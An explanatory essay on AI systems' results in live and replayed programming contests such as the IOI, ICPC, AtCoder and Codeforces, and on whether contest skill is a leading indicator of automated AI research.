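# AI in programming contests and what it says about the automation of AI research

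## What programming contests measure and what AI research involves

In competitive programming, people solve stated puzzles by writing short programs that must run within limits on time and memory, and a server checks each program automatically. University students have competed since 1970. AI systems now win such contests. In 2026, an OpenAI system beat every human finalist in both divisions of a world final in Tokyo, as Understanding AI reported in *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

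Some developers and forecasters take victories like this as a sign that AI will soon automate AI research, meaning that AI systems would do the engineering, run the experiments, choose the ideas and judge the results needed to build better AI systems. They treat contest skill as a leading indicator of research automation, a measure that rises earlier and helps predict it. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much the work of contestants overlaps with that of AI researchers.

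### A contest problem and its grading

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a paper on an early AI system for programming contests, reprints a medium-difficulty problem called "Backspace". The contestant's program receives two strings of lower-case letters, s and t. Someone types s one letter at a time but may press Backspace in place of any letter. Backspace deletes the last letter still on the screen, or does nothing if the screen is empty. The program must print YES if some choice of Backspaces leaves exactly t on the screen, and NO otherwise. For example, "ababa" can produce "ba" but not "bb". The input may contain up to 200,000 letters in total, and the program has two seconds and 256 megabytes of memory.

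Those limits rule out the obvious method of trying every possible set of Backspaces. Each letter is either typed or replaced with a Backspace, so a string of n letters allows 2^n choices, which is more than a million billion for 50 letters.

A fast method reads both strings from right to left. If the last letters match, the program keeps that letter and moves one place left in both strings. If they differ, the typist must have pressed Backspace instead of typing the last letter of s, which also removes the letter before it, so the program moves two places left in s and none in t. Once every letter of t has a match, the answer is YES, because further Backspaces can clear whatever is left of s. If s runs out first, the answer is NO. With "ababa" and "bb", the program compares each "a" in s, from right to left, with the final "b" of t and skips two places each time, until s runs out. The program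 visits each letter at most once, so 200,000 letters take about 200,000 steps, which is well within two seconds.

Li and colleagues divide the contestant's work into understanding the problem statement, devising a fast enough algorithm, and implementing it correctly. The problem "Backspace" needs about 25 lines of code, and harder problems can need over a hundred. A single unusual input that the contestant overlooked is enough to make an otherwise sound program fail.

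The server then runs the program on hidden tests. The contestant has seen only a few sample inputs with their correct outputs, and learns whether the program passed but not always why it failed. Nobody reads the code for elegance or asks for a proof. This automatic grading is only as good as the tests. Li and colleagues found that in older collections of contest problems, between 30 and 60 percent of apparent passes were false because there were too few tests to expose wrong programs. They reduced the figure to 4 percent by adding tests.

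Automatic grading is a large part of contests' appeal to AI developers. OpenAI (2025), in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, calls the problems "objectively gradable" and therefore an ideal testbed. Automatic grading also helps in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training adjusts the model towards the attempts that earned a reward. Hidden tests can supply that reward millions of times without a human judge. Contest skill is therefore among the abilities that developers can train most directly, and it could get well ahead of abilities that nobody knows how to grade.

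### Four arenas

Codeforces is a website that holds frequent programming rounds, each of which drew tens of thousands of entrants when Li and colleagues described it. Speed counts heavily in its standard format. Under Codeforces' published scoring table, a 500-point problem loses 2 points for every minute until the contestant solves it and a 2,500-point problem loses 10, though a solution always keeps at least 30 percent of the full value. The server runs only a handful of preliminary tests during the round and the complete set afterwards, so a program that passed the preliminary tests can still fail. OpenAI concedes that the time-based scoring favours a machine, which can work on all the problems at once.

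The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a contest for secondary-school students, who compete as individuals. Under the 2026 rules, they face three problems on each of two days and have five hours each day. Each problem is worth 100 points, for a total of 600, and consists of subtasks with different restrictions on the input, so a correct but slow program can earn the points for small inputs. A program's worst test case in a subtask determines its score for that subtask. Contestants keep their best result for each subtask across all submissions, so someone who earns 30 and 10 points on two subtasks with one program, then 0 and 40 with another, ends with 70.

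Contestants may submit at most 50 programs per problem, and after each one they see their score on every subtask. Fifty is generous for a person, but an AI system can generate thousands of candidate programs, so part of its task is choosing which ones to submit. About one contestant in twelve receives a gold medal, according to *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026). The range of topics is also known. The committee that selects the problems works from a draft syllabus (IOI, 2025) that sorts topics in mathematics and computer science into six categories, from fully included to explicitly excluded.

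The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is for university teams of three. Nearly 61,000 students entered its regional contests in the 2026 season, according to the ICPC, and the best teams go on to the World Finals, where each team has five hours and one computer. The judges give no partial credit. They either accept a program or reject it with a label such as "wrong answer" or "time-limit exceeded". Teams rank by the number of problems solved, and ties go to the team with less total time. Each rejected attempt at a problem that the team later solves adds 20 minutes, so a problem solved 90 minutes into the contest after two rejections adds 130 minutes to the team's total. The 2025 final had 12 problems. Before each final, the judges solve every problem themselves in at least two groups of programming languages, so contestants know that a solution exists within the limits.

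AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, invites its strongest players to the World Tour Finals in Tokyo. For 2026, AtCoder chose 12 finalists for an algorithm division and 12 for a heuristic division, based on their placings in its 2025 contests. Like the other contests described here, the algorithm final uses problems with exact answers. It lasted seven hours and had five problems, worth between 900 and 2,500 points according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm*.

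In a heuristic contest, the goal is to find a better solution to a problem whose optimal solution is hard to find, according to AtCoder's *THIRD Programming Contest 2026* (2026). For example, when planning delivery routes for a large fleet of vans, any plan can be scored by its total distance, but hardly anyone can prove that a plan is the best possible. Finalists in AtCoder's World Tour Finals spend the whole contest on one problem, with ten hours in 2025 and two days with an overnight break in 2026. They can resubmit every five minutes without penalty and see a provisional ranking during the contest. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*, the server then runs each finalist's last valid submission on inputs not used for the provisional ranking, so a program tuned too closely to the visible scores can drop in the final ranking.

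### What a rating means

Codeforces gives its regular entrants a rating, a single number that rises and falls with their results. Mike Mirzayanov, the site's founder, described the system as very close to the one that Arpad Elo devised for chess. For players A and B with ratings Ra and Rb, Elo's formula is:

Expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra) / 400))

In chess a win scores 1 and a draw one half. On Codeforces the formula gives the probability that A finishes above B in a round. Equal ratings give 0.5, and a lead of 200 points gives 0.76. The 400 in the formula is a convention. According to *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024), a set of University at Buffalo course notes on chess data, Elo wanted a round number for the gap at which the stronger player scores about 75 percent. The US Chess Federation already treated 200 points as the width of a class of players, and the formula uses twice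 that gap. Every 400 points of difference multiplies the higher-rated player's odds by ten.

A player can outrank nearly everyone on Codeforces and still almost never beat the best. In April 2026 the top-rated player was Benq, at 3792. A player rated 2724, which OpenAI estimates is the 99.8th percentile of Codeforces competitors, trails Benq by 1,068 points. The odds against that player are 10^(1,068/400) to 1, or about 468 to 1, which gives an expected score of about 0.2 percent. A player rated 3455 trails by 337 points, which gives odds of about 7 to 1 against and an expected score of about 13 percent.

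After each round, Codeforces compares a player's actual place with an expected place, which is 1 plus the sum of the probabilities of losing to each of the other entrants. A player who does better than expected gains rating. The calculation uses only the order of finish, so a rating describes standing among the people who compete, not how many problems the player solved or how hard they were. Ratings also stop being informative above the strongest human. If a contestant beats everyone in every round, the results set a lower bound on its rating but no upper bound, because a higher rating always fits the record better.

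### The work of AI research

Ficek and colleagues' project is a fair example of what AI research consists of. To train language models from the chip maker Nvidia for programming contests, they first wrote software that packaged 22,000 existing problems into a form that a computer could run and grade, and they removed cases with inconsistent verdicts. They then trained two models in different ways and tested them at several stages. They used reinforcement learning only on the smaller model, partly because of the computing power the larger one would have needed. When that stage helped less than an earlier one, they offered a hypothesis to explain why, but they had no server with the correct answer to check it against.

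The table separates such work into six parts and gives a rough judgement of how closely each resembles a contest problem.

| Part of the work | What researchers do | Resemblance to a contest problem |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and debugging code | Turn an idea into working changes to a large body of existing software | Partial: close for small, well-specified pieces, weaker for the rest |
| Making training code faster | Rewrite slow steps so that the same chips complete more training per hour | Strong: speed is a number, and a program can compare the outputs |
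| Running experiments | Set up training runs, watch them, and repair or restart them | Weak: one attempt can take days and cost a great deal |
| Choosing questions | Decide which ideas deserve an experiment | None |
| Interpreting results | Decide whether a difference is real, an accident or a mistake in the set-up | Slight, and mainly in heuristic contests |
| Obtaining compute | Secure chips, electricity and money, and a share of them for the project | None: organisers give human contestants equivalent machines |

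Making code faster is the part of AI research most like a programming contest because it has nearly all the features that make a contest gradable. An engineer can measure the time per training step, try a change, confirm that the numerical results haven't changed, and measure again. This is essentially a heuristic contest, and the knowledge of efficient algorithms that wins algorithm contests is also useful in it.

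Ordinary research coding has less in common with contests. A contestant starts with an empty file and a complete statement of the task, while researchers usually start with thousands of lines of other people's code and a request that leaves much unsaid. Some of the worst bugs in research code make a model slightly worse without producing an error message. An AI system that does this work has to be an agent, a model that uses tools over many steps, for instance by running code, reading the output and deciding what to try next.

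Researchers use "research taste" to mean skill in choosing questions and experiments that are worth the effort and in interpreting the results. In programming contests, the problem setters choose the questions. They decide what is worth asking and whether it is possible to solve without being trivial or hopelessly hard. AtCoder bars setters from competing in contests they help prepare and adjusts their season totals to compensate, so the rankings don't measure this skill. Heuristic contests require some interpretation of results, since finalists have to guess whether a gain on the provisional inputs will hold on new ones. Algorithm contests require hardly any, because the grader determines whether a solution is correct.

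### Three ways to be a leading indicator

The claim that programming skill is a leading indicator of research automation can mean three things, and evidence for one may not bear on the others.

The weakest claim is that AI reaches a given standard in contests before it reaches a corresponding standard in research. Testing this claim requires dated measurements of both abilities against thresholds fixed in advance, and the gap between the two dates must stay roughly stable from one threshold to the next. Order alone proves little, since a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, long before any AI system could do useful research, and nobody could have predicted the later date from the earlier one. Nobody can also measure the gap for a standard that research systems have not yet reached, which limits this kind of evidence.

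Contest scores correlate with research ability if models that do better in contests also do better at research tasks. Testing this requires many models that have taken both kinds of test. Newer and larger models tend to be better at almost everything, so the two scores would rise together even if contest practice contributed nothing to research. A useful comparison therefore holds general ability fixed, for example by looking at models of similar age and size. A stronger test would train one copy of a model intensively on contest problems, leave another copy unchanged, and give both the same research tasks. If the training improves only the contest score, then a high contest score may reflect a model's training more than its value for research. Correlation also becomes less useful once most models solve nearly every contest problem, because their scores no longer differ enough to rank them.

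The claim with the largest consequences is that cheaper, better programming causes AI research to go faster, because programming is an input to research. Testing this claim means measuring research uplift, the factor by which AI help speeds up research as a whole, as distinct from single tasks. That requires an account of how researchers spend their time, along with either comparisons of research teams with and without the help or detailed records from laboratories. If coding takes half of a project's time and nothing else changes, even instantaneous coding can only double the pace. The causal claim does not strictly depend on contests, since a laboratory benefits from AI that can write the laboratory's own code. Anyone who argues from contest scores to faster research also has to show that skill at short, fully specified puzzles carries over to that code.

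## Results of AI systems in live contests

A language model learns from text collected from the internet, which includes thousands of old contest problems along with their solutions. A good score on an old problem may therefore reflect memory as much as skill. Live contests largely remove that doubt because the setters keep the problems secret until the clock starts. They also set the AI system against people who are trying to win. The main results since 2024, in order, are:

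| Contest | AI system | Outcome against the human entrants |
|---|---|---|
| IOI, 2024 | OpenAI's o1-ioi | 49th percentile |
| AtCoder heuristic final, July 2025 | OpenAI | Second, behind one of 12 finalists |
| IOI, summer 2025 | OpenAI | Behind five of 330 contestants |
| ICPC World Finals, September 2025 | OpenAI | 12 of 12 problems; best team 11 |
| ICPC World Finals, September 2025 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 10 of 12 problems; one team ahead |
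| AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, December 2025 | Sakana AI's ALE-Agent | First, ahead of 804 people |
| Three Codeforces rounds, March 2026 | GrandCode | First in each, by its developers' account |
| AtCoder heuristic final, July 2026 | OpenAI | First |
| AtCoder algorithm final, July 2026 | OpenAI | 8,300 points; best human 4,300 |
| IOI, August 2026 | Nvidia's Ultra-CC | 535.4 points; best human 498.27 |

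Developers usually said that their systems had competed under the same conditions as the humans. The time limit was generally the same, but supervision, computing power and the method of entry differed a great deal.

### Two olympiads and a heuristic final

OpenAI entered the 2024 IOI with o1-ioi, a version of its o1 reasoning model with extra training on programming and a hand-built procedure for choosing what to submit. According to OpenAI's 2025 paper on competitive programming, o1-ioi scored 213 of 600 points and placed in the 49th percentile. About half of IOI contestants win a medal, according to Ficek and colleagues, so o1-ioi finished just below the cutoff for a bronze medal.

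The limit of 50 submissions per problem greatly reduced the system's score. When OpenAI later allowed the same system 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362, enough for gold. The system could evidently write good programs but was poor at telling them from bad ones.

In July 2025 another OpenAI system competed in the heuristic division of AtCoder's World Tour Finals. It worked for ten hours without human help, under the same conditions as the finalists, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). The system led for most of the contest. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who competes as Psyho, then overtook it and won narrowly, as Understanding AI reported. The system finished ahead of the other 11 finalists. Understanding AI added that OpenAI's models were not yet good enough for the algorithm division,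 where a nearly right answer earns no points.

The IOI took place in Sucre, Bolivia, a couple of weeks later. OpenAI researcher Sheryl Hsu said the company's system ranked sixth when placed among the 330 human contestants, which is about the 98th percentile. Blockchain News' *OpenAI Enters 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics* (2025) reported OpenAI's statement that it had entered an online track and followed the same time and submission limits as the human contestants.

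It is doubtful how far anyone outside the company could check this. According to IOI's *General Assembly Minutes of the Meetings* (2025), the olympiad's president, Sun Teck Tan, told national delegates that one company was competing on site under supervision. Four others were competing remotely, and he said the organisers could not guarantee the extent of human intervention for those four. He did not name the companies, but an online entry suggests that OpenAI was among the four.

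The plan angered some delegates, mainly because they had heard so little about it. Mexico and Canada asked how much the companies were paying and got no figure. Australia raised concerns about claims some companies had made on social media about other competitions. In a straw poll, a solid majority was "mostly okay" with going ahead, on the understanding that this implied no support for AI contests at future olympiads. The organisers also made companies wait a week before announcing results.

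### The ICPC World Finals of 2025

University teams competed in the ICPC in Baku on 4 September 2025. OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems. OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad, quoted in Willison (2025), said the system's first submission was correct on 11 problems and the hardest took nine submissions. GPT-5, which was already public, and an unreleased experimental model both wrote solutions, and the experimental model chose which to submit. The models could run code but had no internet access. Rohaninejad said OpenAI had trained neither specifically for the ICPC.

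The best of the 139 human teams solved 11 problems, as Rohaninejad also noted.

Google's entry was an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a model that works on several lines of reasoning in parallel. Lin and Cheng (2025) report in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that it started ten minutes after the teams and solved eight problems within 45 minutes and two more within three hours. Its total time, which the ICPC calculates by adding up the time for each solved problem, was 677 minutes. This result would have placed it second.

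Gemini also solved Problem C, which no human team solved. The task was to fill a set of reservoirs as quickly as possible through a network of ducts. Each duct can be open, closed or partly open, so there are infinitely many settings and a program cannot try them all. Gemini's solution gives each reservoir a priority and calculates the settings that produce the best flow for those priorities. It then searches for the priorities that make this best flow lowest. By the minimax theorem, a result from game theory, that lowest value gives the answer to the original problem. The search is fast because a graph of the best flow against the priorities is shaped like a bowl, so the program can keep narrowing the range that contains the lowest point.

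The Decoder wrote that no human team solved the problem on which OpenAI needed nine submissions, but this is probably a mistake. Problem C was the only one that no human team solved. OpenAI's experimental model solved the nine-submission problem after GPT-5 had solved the other 11, and a commenter in a Codeforces discussion started by jonathanirvings noted that OpenAI credited GPT-5 with C. If so, the winning team also solved the problem that took OpenAI nine submissions.

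OpenAI said that it had competed under the same conditions as the students. According to the company's account in The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025), its system received the same PDF of problems, had the same five hours and sent its programs to an official judge. Romero (2025), in *A Tandem of GPT-5 And [Mystery Model] Has Beaten the Best Human*, quotes a longer list of identical conditions, including the hidden tests, the memory limits and the hardware. This list seems to describe how the judges ran the finished programs rather than the computers used to write them, since GPT-5 does not run on a contestant's computer.

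Another commenter in the Codeforces discussion quoted the ICPC's announcement, which described OpenAI as "not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment". The commenter took this to mean that OpenAI had given itself easier conditions than Google, whose system ran in conditions closer to those of the contest.

Others asked whether an AI system could cheat by making huge numbers of submissions. The ICPC sets no firm limit, so an entrant could submit programs just to learn about the hidden tests from the verdicts. This is implausible given that OpenAI made 20 submissions for 12 problems and Google, according to a reply in the same discussion, made 17 for 10. The ICPC also doesn't reveal which test a program failed. The counts don't show how many programs each system wrote and discarded before submitting one.

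VentureBeat's *Google and OpenAI's coding wins at university competition show enterprise AI* (2025) noted that the AI models did not technically compete alongside the teams, although the ICPC supervised their participation. Lin and Cheng state that the ICPC confirmed Gemini's solutions were complete and accepted, but did not review the system, the process or the underlying model.

### An open heuristic contest

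AtCoder also runs open heuristic contests, which attract people who solve optimisation problems for a living. On 14 December 2025, ALE-Agent, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, won AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058. It had special permission to enter, as it had for several earlier contests. Sakana AI calls this the first known win by an AI agent in a major real-time optimisation contest.

Entrants had four hours to write a program that plans production over 500 steps. The program can buy machines that make apples, machines that make those machines, and so on up a hierarchy. Spending on the higher levels produces nothing at first, but the gains compound later, so the hard part is deciding early which line of machines to build up.

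The setters expected entrants to compare many broad plans and then improve the promising ones. The standard way to improve a plan is simulated annealing, in which a program makes random changes and accepts some harmful ones early on so that it doesn't get stuck with the first decent plan it finds. ALE-Agent's program built an initial plan by repeatedly taking the step that looked best, and it assigned value to machines that were not yet running. During the annealing it also rebuilt large parts of the plan, where most entrants would change a step or two. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees these contests at AtCoder, said that the runner-up, a programmer known as yosupo, also used large changes but that ALE-Agent rebuilt its plans in more varied ways.

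Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected language models to do badly on it because he thought a good score required insight gained from experimenting with the problem. The result stunned him. After reading the system's logs, he concluded that it had never found the insight he had in mind, and he still considered people better at that part. ALE-Agent had made up for this with more trial and error than any person could do. This suggests that many quick trials that take little compute can partly replace insight. That would help less in AI research, where a single trial can occupy many chips for days.

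Sakana AI disclosed its resource use in unusual detail. ALE-Agent made 2,654 calls to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, about 20 a minute over the four-hour contest. The total cost was about $1,300, including roughly $1,000 in model fees.

The company also published the system's record in earlier contests, where it had often placed high but never won. Its combined results correspond to a rating of 2592, which would rank 66th among the site's active users. Iwata observed that ALE-Agent usually picked an approach the setters had foreseen and did well by implementing and tuning it better than most contestants, especially in short contests.

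### GrandCode on Codeforces

In March 2026 the group DeepReinforce entered three Codeforces rounds with GrandCode, a system built on Qwen 3.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. *GrandCode* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system placed first in all three rounds and finished every problem before anyone else, and describes it as the first AI system to beat all human participants consistently in live contests.

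Two of the three rounds, 1087 and 1089, were in Division 2, which Codeforces aims at lower-rated players. Stronger players can join these rounds unofficially, but they have less reason to, since their ratings don't change. Only Round 1088 combined both divisions, so the claim that GrandCode beat the best players on the site rests mainly on that round. GrandCode finished it in one hour and 41 minutes of the two and a half hours allowed.

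Li, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that Codeforces has policies against AI-generated content and removes accounts it suspects of using AI. They entered GrandCode under ordinary-looking usernames, a different one for each round. Because high-placed accounts attract more scrutiny, they waited until the human participants had nearly finished before submitting the full set of solutions.

Waiting lowers a solution's score on Codeforces, so each round has two published scores. One is the score the single account received after the wait. The other is the sum of what each solution would have earned if submitted as soon as it was ready, and it leaves out some penalties for rejected attempts. The single account's scores are 9 to 18 percent lower but were still high enough for first place in each round. They are fairer to compare with human scores because they come from an actual place in the standings.

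Nobody outside the group supervised these runs as the ICPC supervised OpenAI and Google. The hidden tests confirmed that the programs were correct, and the standings are public, but readers have to take it on trust that GrandCode produced the programs without human help. The secrecy also affected other entrants, because ratings depend on the order of finish and everyone GrandCode beat finished one place lower than they otherwise would have.

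### AtCoder's finals of 2026

OpenAI returned to Tokyo in July 2026 and entered both divisions. The organisers had chosen a heuristic problem that they thought would suit people. Psyho, who had beaten OpenAI's system the year before, wrote after the two days that the 2026 system had "completely demolished" the human competitors. He told Understanding AI that people would probably need at least a few more days to match its score, but stressed that this was hard to estimate.

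The algorithm final followed the next day. OpenAI's system solved the first three problems, A, B and C, in under an hour. It then made several failed attempts at D and E, which Psyho described as unusually hard even by AtCoder's standards. It solved D after about three hours and E later in the seven-hour contest. The system scored 8,300 points, nearly twice the 4,300 scored by the best human, who competes as tourist.

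The system and the humans found different problems hard. None of the 12 finalists solved problem C in seven hours, while the system solved it in less than one. At least one finalist solved problem D, which took the system about three hours. The system's lead would probably have been smaller if the setters had picked five problems more like D. But the system solved every problem, so this is a reason to doubt the size of its lead, not that it was ahead.

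Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works at OpenAI, said during the broadcast that the result had surprised him. When the company tested the system on earlier contests, it had typically solved every problem in under an hour. He described it as a single model, comparable to GPT-5.6, which was then forthcoming, with a little extra software for applying more computing power to a problem. It had no internet access. He said OpenAI could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier.

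The match was an exhibition at an event that OpenAI sponsored. AtCoder offered 600,000 yen to any finalist who won the contest and also beat the AI system, and nobody claimed it.

### The IOI of 2026

The 2026 olympiad was held in Tashkent in August. Xu Qiwen of China came first among nearly 400 contestants with 498.27 points, according to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026). The gold medal cutoff was 361.12. Ficek and colleagues ran Ultra-CC, the larger of their two Nvidia models, on the same problems during the contest and scored 535.4. They know of no earlier AI system that outscored the best human on a set of IOI problems. The Decoder had named this olympiad as OpenAI's likely next target, but no other laboratory appears to have published a score for it.

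The system had the same time and submission limits as the contestants, and no internet access. But Ficek and colleagues acknowledge that it was not an official entrant and that nobody from the IOI supervised the run. They used up to 760 of Nvidia's GB300 chips at once.

They had also adapted the system to this one contest, using the previous year's problems for practice. They stored the model's numbers at lower precision and made other adjustments, which together made each chip produce text 3.7 times as fast. The average score from a single attempt at each of the 2025 problems fell from 59.4 to 52.8 percent of the maximum. They accepted this loss because the faster model could write up to 1,800 candidate programs per problem within the time limit.

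After the contest they ran their standard procedure five more times, without most of the special adaptations. The scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8 and averaged 521.72. At least one of the five runs would have finished just behind Xu, but the average was more than 20 points above his score.

### What "the same conditions" leaves unequal

Contest rules give everyone the same number of hours, but an AI developer can fit far more work into an hour than a contestant can. At the IOI, each person has ten hours and one computer. Nvidia's 760 chips would have supplied 7,600 chip-hours if all of them had run for the full ten hours. At an assumed price of $4 per chip-hour, used only to give a sense of scale, that is about $30,000 for one entry. The contrast is greater at the ICPC, where three students take turns at one keyboard while an AI system works on all 12 problems at once. Ficek and colleagues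 acknowledge that their own comparison used the same time and submission limits but not equal resources.

How much the computing power behind a result matters depends on the question. The number of chips is irrelevant to whether an AI system can solve these problems at all within a few hours. A company deciding whether to replace programmers would care about cost. ALE-Agent's $1,300 comes to $325 an hour, which is expensive for a programmer's time but not for a problem worth solving well. For AI research, the chips matter most, because a laboratory can't use the same chips to run AI programmers and train models at the same time. OpenAI hasn't published comparable figures for its wins at the ICPC or in Tokyo, so outsiders can't work out what those results cost.

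The human opponents also differ between contests. IOI contestants are at school and ICPC contestants are at university. Both groups are exceptionally good, but neither includes the best programmers of all ages. AtCoder's finals come closest to including them, so the 2026 results in Tokyo are better evidence that AI systems have overtaken the strongest humans than the IOI or ICPC results are.

Supervision is the easiest inequality to fix. Hidden tests establish that a program works, but not whether a person restarted a stuck system, picked between two answers or gave it a hint. There is no evidence that anyone did so in these contests, but several of the results depend on the developer's word. At the 2025 olympiad, the IOI's scientific committee said it strongly preferred that companies bring their hardware to the contest, where the IOI could monitor them and enforce limits, to prevent uncontrolled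 human intervention and leaks of the problems. Bringing hardware to the contest would also limit computing power, since it would be hard to transport a system of, for example, 760 chips.

Sponsorship complicates the organisers' role as referees. OpenAI sponsored the AtCoder event and, in 2025, became a new sponsor of the IOI, which had just lost a major sponsor. A comment under pykello's forum post, *ICPC 2025 World Finals Results*, also lists it as a top-tier sponsor of that year's ICPC final. Sponsorship could make organisers more willing to accept loose conditions or describe them generously, though it can't change an automatic grader's verdict. The IOI delegates who asked about payments evidently had this kind of influence in mind.

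A single contest is also a poor guide to typical performance. Nvidia's five extra runs help, but all used the same six problems, so they measure how much the score varies by chance between runs, not how the system would do on other problems. ALE-Agent's record is more informative because it covers many contests. A reader who knew only about its win would have overestimated the system considerably.

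Companies can also choose which results to announce. Five companies attempted the IOI problems in 2025. The organisers required them to delay any announcement, but apparently did not require them to announce their results. When Romero listed that year's contest successes in September, he credited only OpenAI with one at the IOI. Successes are therefore probably overrepresented among published results. This concern applies less to the 2026 finals in Tokyo, where OpenAI competed in public and would have had trouble hiding a defeat.

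More supervision and more contests would not remove the dependence on a grader. On the 2025 IOI problems, the general version of Nvidia's larger model averaged 343.9 points after its first ten submissions per problem and 502.0 after all 50, using the scores from each round to guide the next. Some of that gain comes from having more attempts. On the ICPC problems, where the judges return little more than "accepted" or "rejected", the same procedure raised the average only from 9.0 problems solved to 9.6. Ficek and colleagues suggest that the poorer feedback was the reason. Researchers often get less feedback than either contest provides. They can measure whether a change improved a model, but no judge tells them within a minute whether the experiment was worth running or whether they have understood its result.

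## Ratings and benchmarks computed outside live contests

Live contests are too infrequent to track progress from one model to the next, so most published figures on AI contest skill come from old contests that a developer or university group replays on its own computers. A replay can cover hundreds of problems and dozens of models, but it lacks the main protection of a live contest because the problems, and often their solutions, have been public for months. The testers also make many choices that affect the score.

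### Estimating a Codeforces rating without competing

OpenAI describes its method in an appendix to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*. It used 12 Codeforces rounds for stronger players, held between December 2023 and August 2024, after the models' training data ended. It also searched for signs that the models had seen the problems in training. OpenAI left out one other round because it included an interactive problem, which requires the program to query the judge for information and was inconvenient to grade.

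OpenAI used o3, its strongest model at the time, to write 1,162 programs for each problem. It ranked them with a scoring function it had trained for this purpose and counted the best ten as submissions. It then ran those ten against the complete set of tests and counted the problem as solved if any of them passed. Human contestants see only the results of the preliminary tests during a round, so the conditions were similar but not identical.

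Because Codeforces' time-based scoring favours a machine, OpenAI gave the model the median score of people who solved the same problem with the same number of failed attempts. OpenAI expected that scoring the model on its actual speed would have produced a higher rating.

The model's total points in each round determine its place in the final standings. The last step is to find the rating that makes those places most likely, given the ratings of the human entrants. Suppose a model finishes above players rated 2000 and 2400 but below one rated 2800. Under Elo's formula, a model rated 2400 would have a 0.91 × 0.50 × 0.91, or 0.41, probability of getting all three results. A rating of 2600 gives 0.97 × 0.76 × 0.76, or 0.56, and a rating of 2800 gives 0.99 × 0.91 × 0.50, or 0.45. The best fit is just above 2600. OpenAI did this with all the entrants in its 12 rounds, weighting the results so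 that large rounds did not dominate. It also confirmed that the method recovers the known ratings of human players.

The main published estimates are:

| Model | Announced | Estimated Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 808 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 1258 |
| o1 | September 2024 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi | September 2024 | 2214 |
| o3, early version | December 2024 | 2724 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, upgraded | February 2026 | 3455 |

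GPT-4o, which answers without extended reasoning, did better than 11 percent of Codeforces competitors. OpenAI estimated that o3 would rank among the top 200 active competitors, although the best humans still solved more problems.

OpenAI also replayed the 2024 IOI, where o1-ioi had scored 213 points in the live contest. A later version of o3 scored 395.64, above the gold medal cutoff of about 360, with the same limit of 50 submissions per problem. OpenAI generated 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had used the most computing power.

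The highest figure in the table comes from Google's announcement *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, published on 12 February 2026 (9to5Google, 2026). According to Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026), the company computed the rating itself from 222 problems with a difficulty rating above 1500, taken from Codeforces rounds held between April and October 2025. It allowed a single attempt at each problem. Google's method is much less clear than OpenAI's, because the document does not explain how the results were turned into a rating, whether time penalties applied or how much computing power the model used. It gives no figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, because connections to that model kept timing out.

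### Why simulated ratings can mislead

The number of attempts can matter as much as the choice of model. In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) estimated that OpenAI's o4-mini, at its medium reasoning setting, had a rating of 1793 with one attempt per problem and 2334 with ten. OpenAI reported a rating of 2719 for o4-mini with several attempts and the ability to run code. Zheng and colleagues suspected that running code accounted for most of the remaining difference.

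Selecting which programs to submit has a similar effect. OpenAI's o1-ioi had a rating of 1807 without any special selection procedure. With the same underlying model, rejecting programs that failed the sample tests in the problem statement raised the rating to 2092, and the full selection procedure raised it to 2214. Google's "single attempt" is also hard to compare with anyone else's, since Deep Think explores several lines of reasoning before it gives one answer.

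Ratings from different groups can therefore disagree widely. Zheng and colleagues rated Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1992 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at 889. *LiveOIBench* (Zou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) rated them at 2192 and 1482. Zou and colleagues kept the best of eight programs per problem and compared the models with olympiad contestants whose Codeforces accounts they could identify. Either choice could have affected the ratings. A difference of a couple of hundred points between two models means little unless the same group tested both in the same way.

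At the top of the scale, a rating estimate depends on a few problems. OpenAI's 12 rounds contained 24 problems rated 3000 or harder, and o3 solved three of them. One more solution in a round could have moved o3 past a large share of the strongest entrants. There are also few people rated near 3455 to compare a model with, so an estimate that high is much less certain than one near 2000.

A model's overall rating also doesn't show how uneven its performance can be. On Codeforces, a problem's difficulty rating is the player rating at which someone has an even chance of solving it. A person with o3's rating of 2724 should therefore solve a problem rated 2000 about 98 percent of the time. But for one problem with that rating, only one of o3's 1,162 programs was correct, and OpenAI's selection procedure did not choose it. For a problem rated 2900, o3 wrote 690 correct programs out of 1,162. Difficulty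 ratings reflect what people find hard, and a model can fail on problems that a person with the same overall rating would almost always solve.

Nobody competes against the model in a replay. Human entrants must decide which problem to try next, when to give up and whether to risk submitting a program that has passed only the preliminary tests. OpenAI's method assigns the model a typical human solving time for each problem it solves and counts no time for problems it fails to solve. Developers can also rerun a replay after improving their procedure, whereas a live contestant has one chance.

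### Leaked problems and weak tests

A benchmark is contaminated if its problems or their solutions are in a model's training data. The usual precaution is to use only problems published after that data ends. Zheng and colleagues collected each problem as it appeared in a contest, before anyone had posted a solution. This protects the results for existing models, but later models can train on the same problems, so a benchmark has to keep adding new ones. A model with internet access can also look up a solution that was never in its training data.

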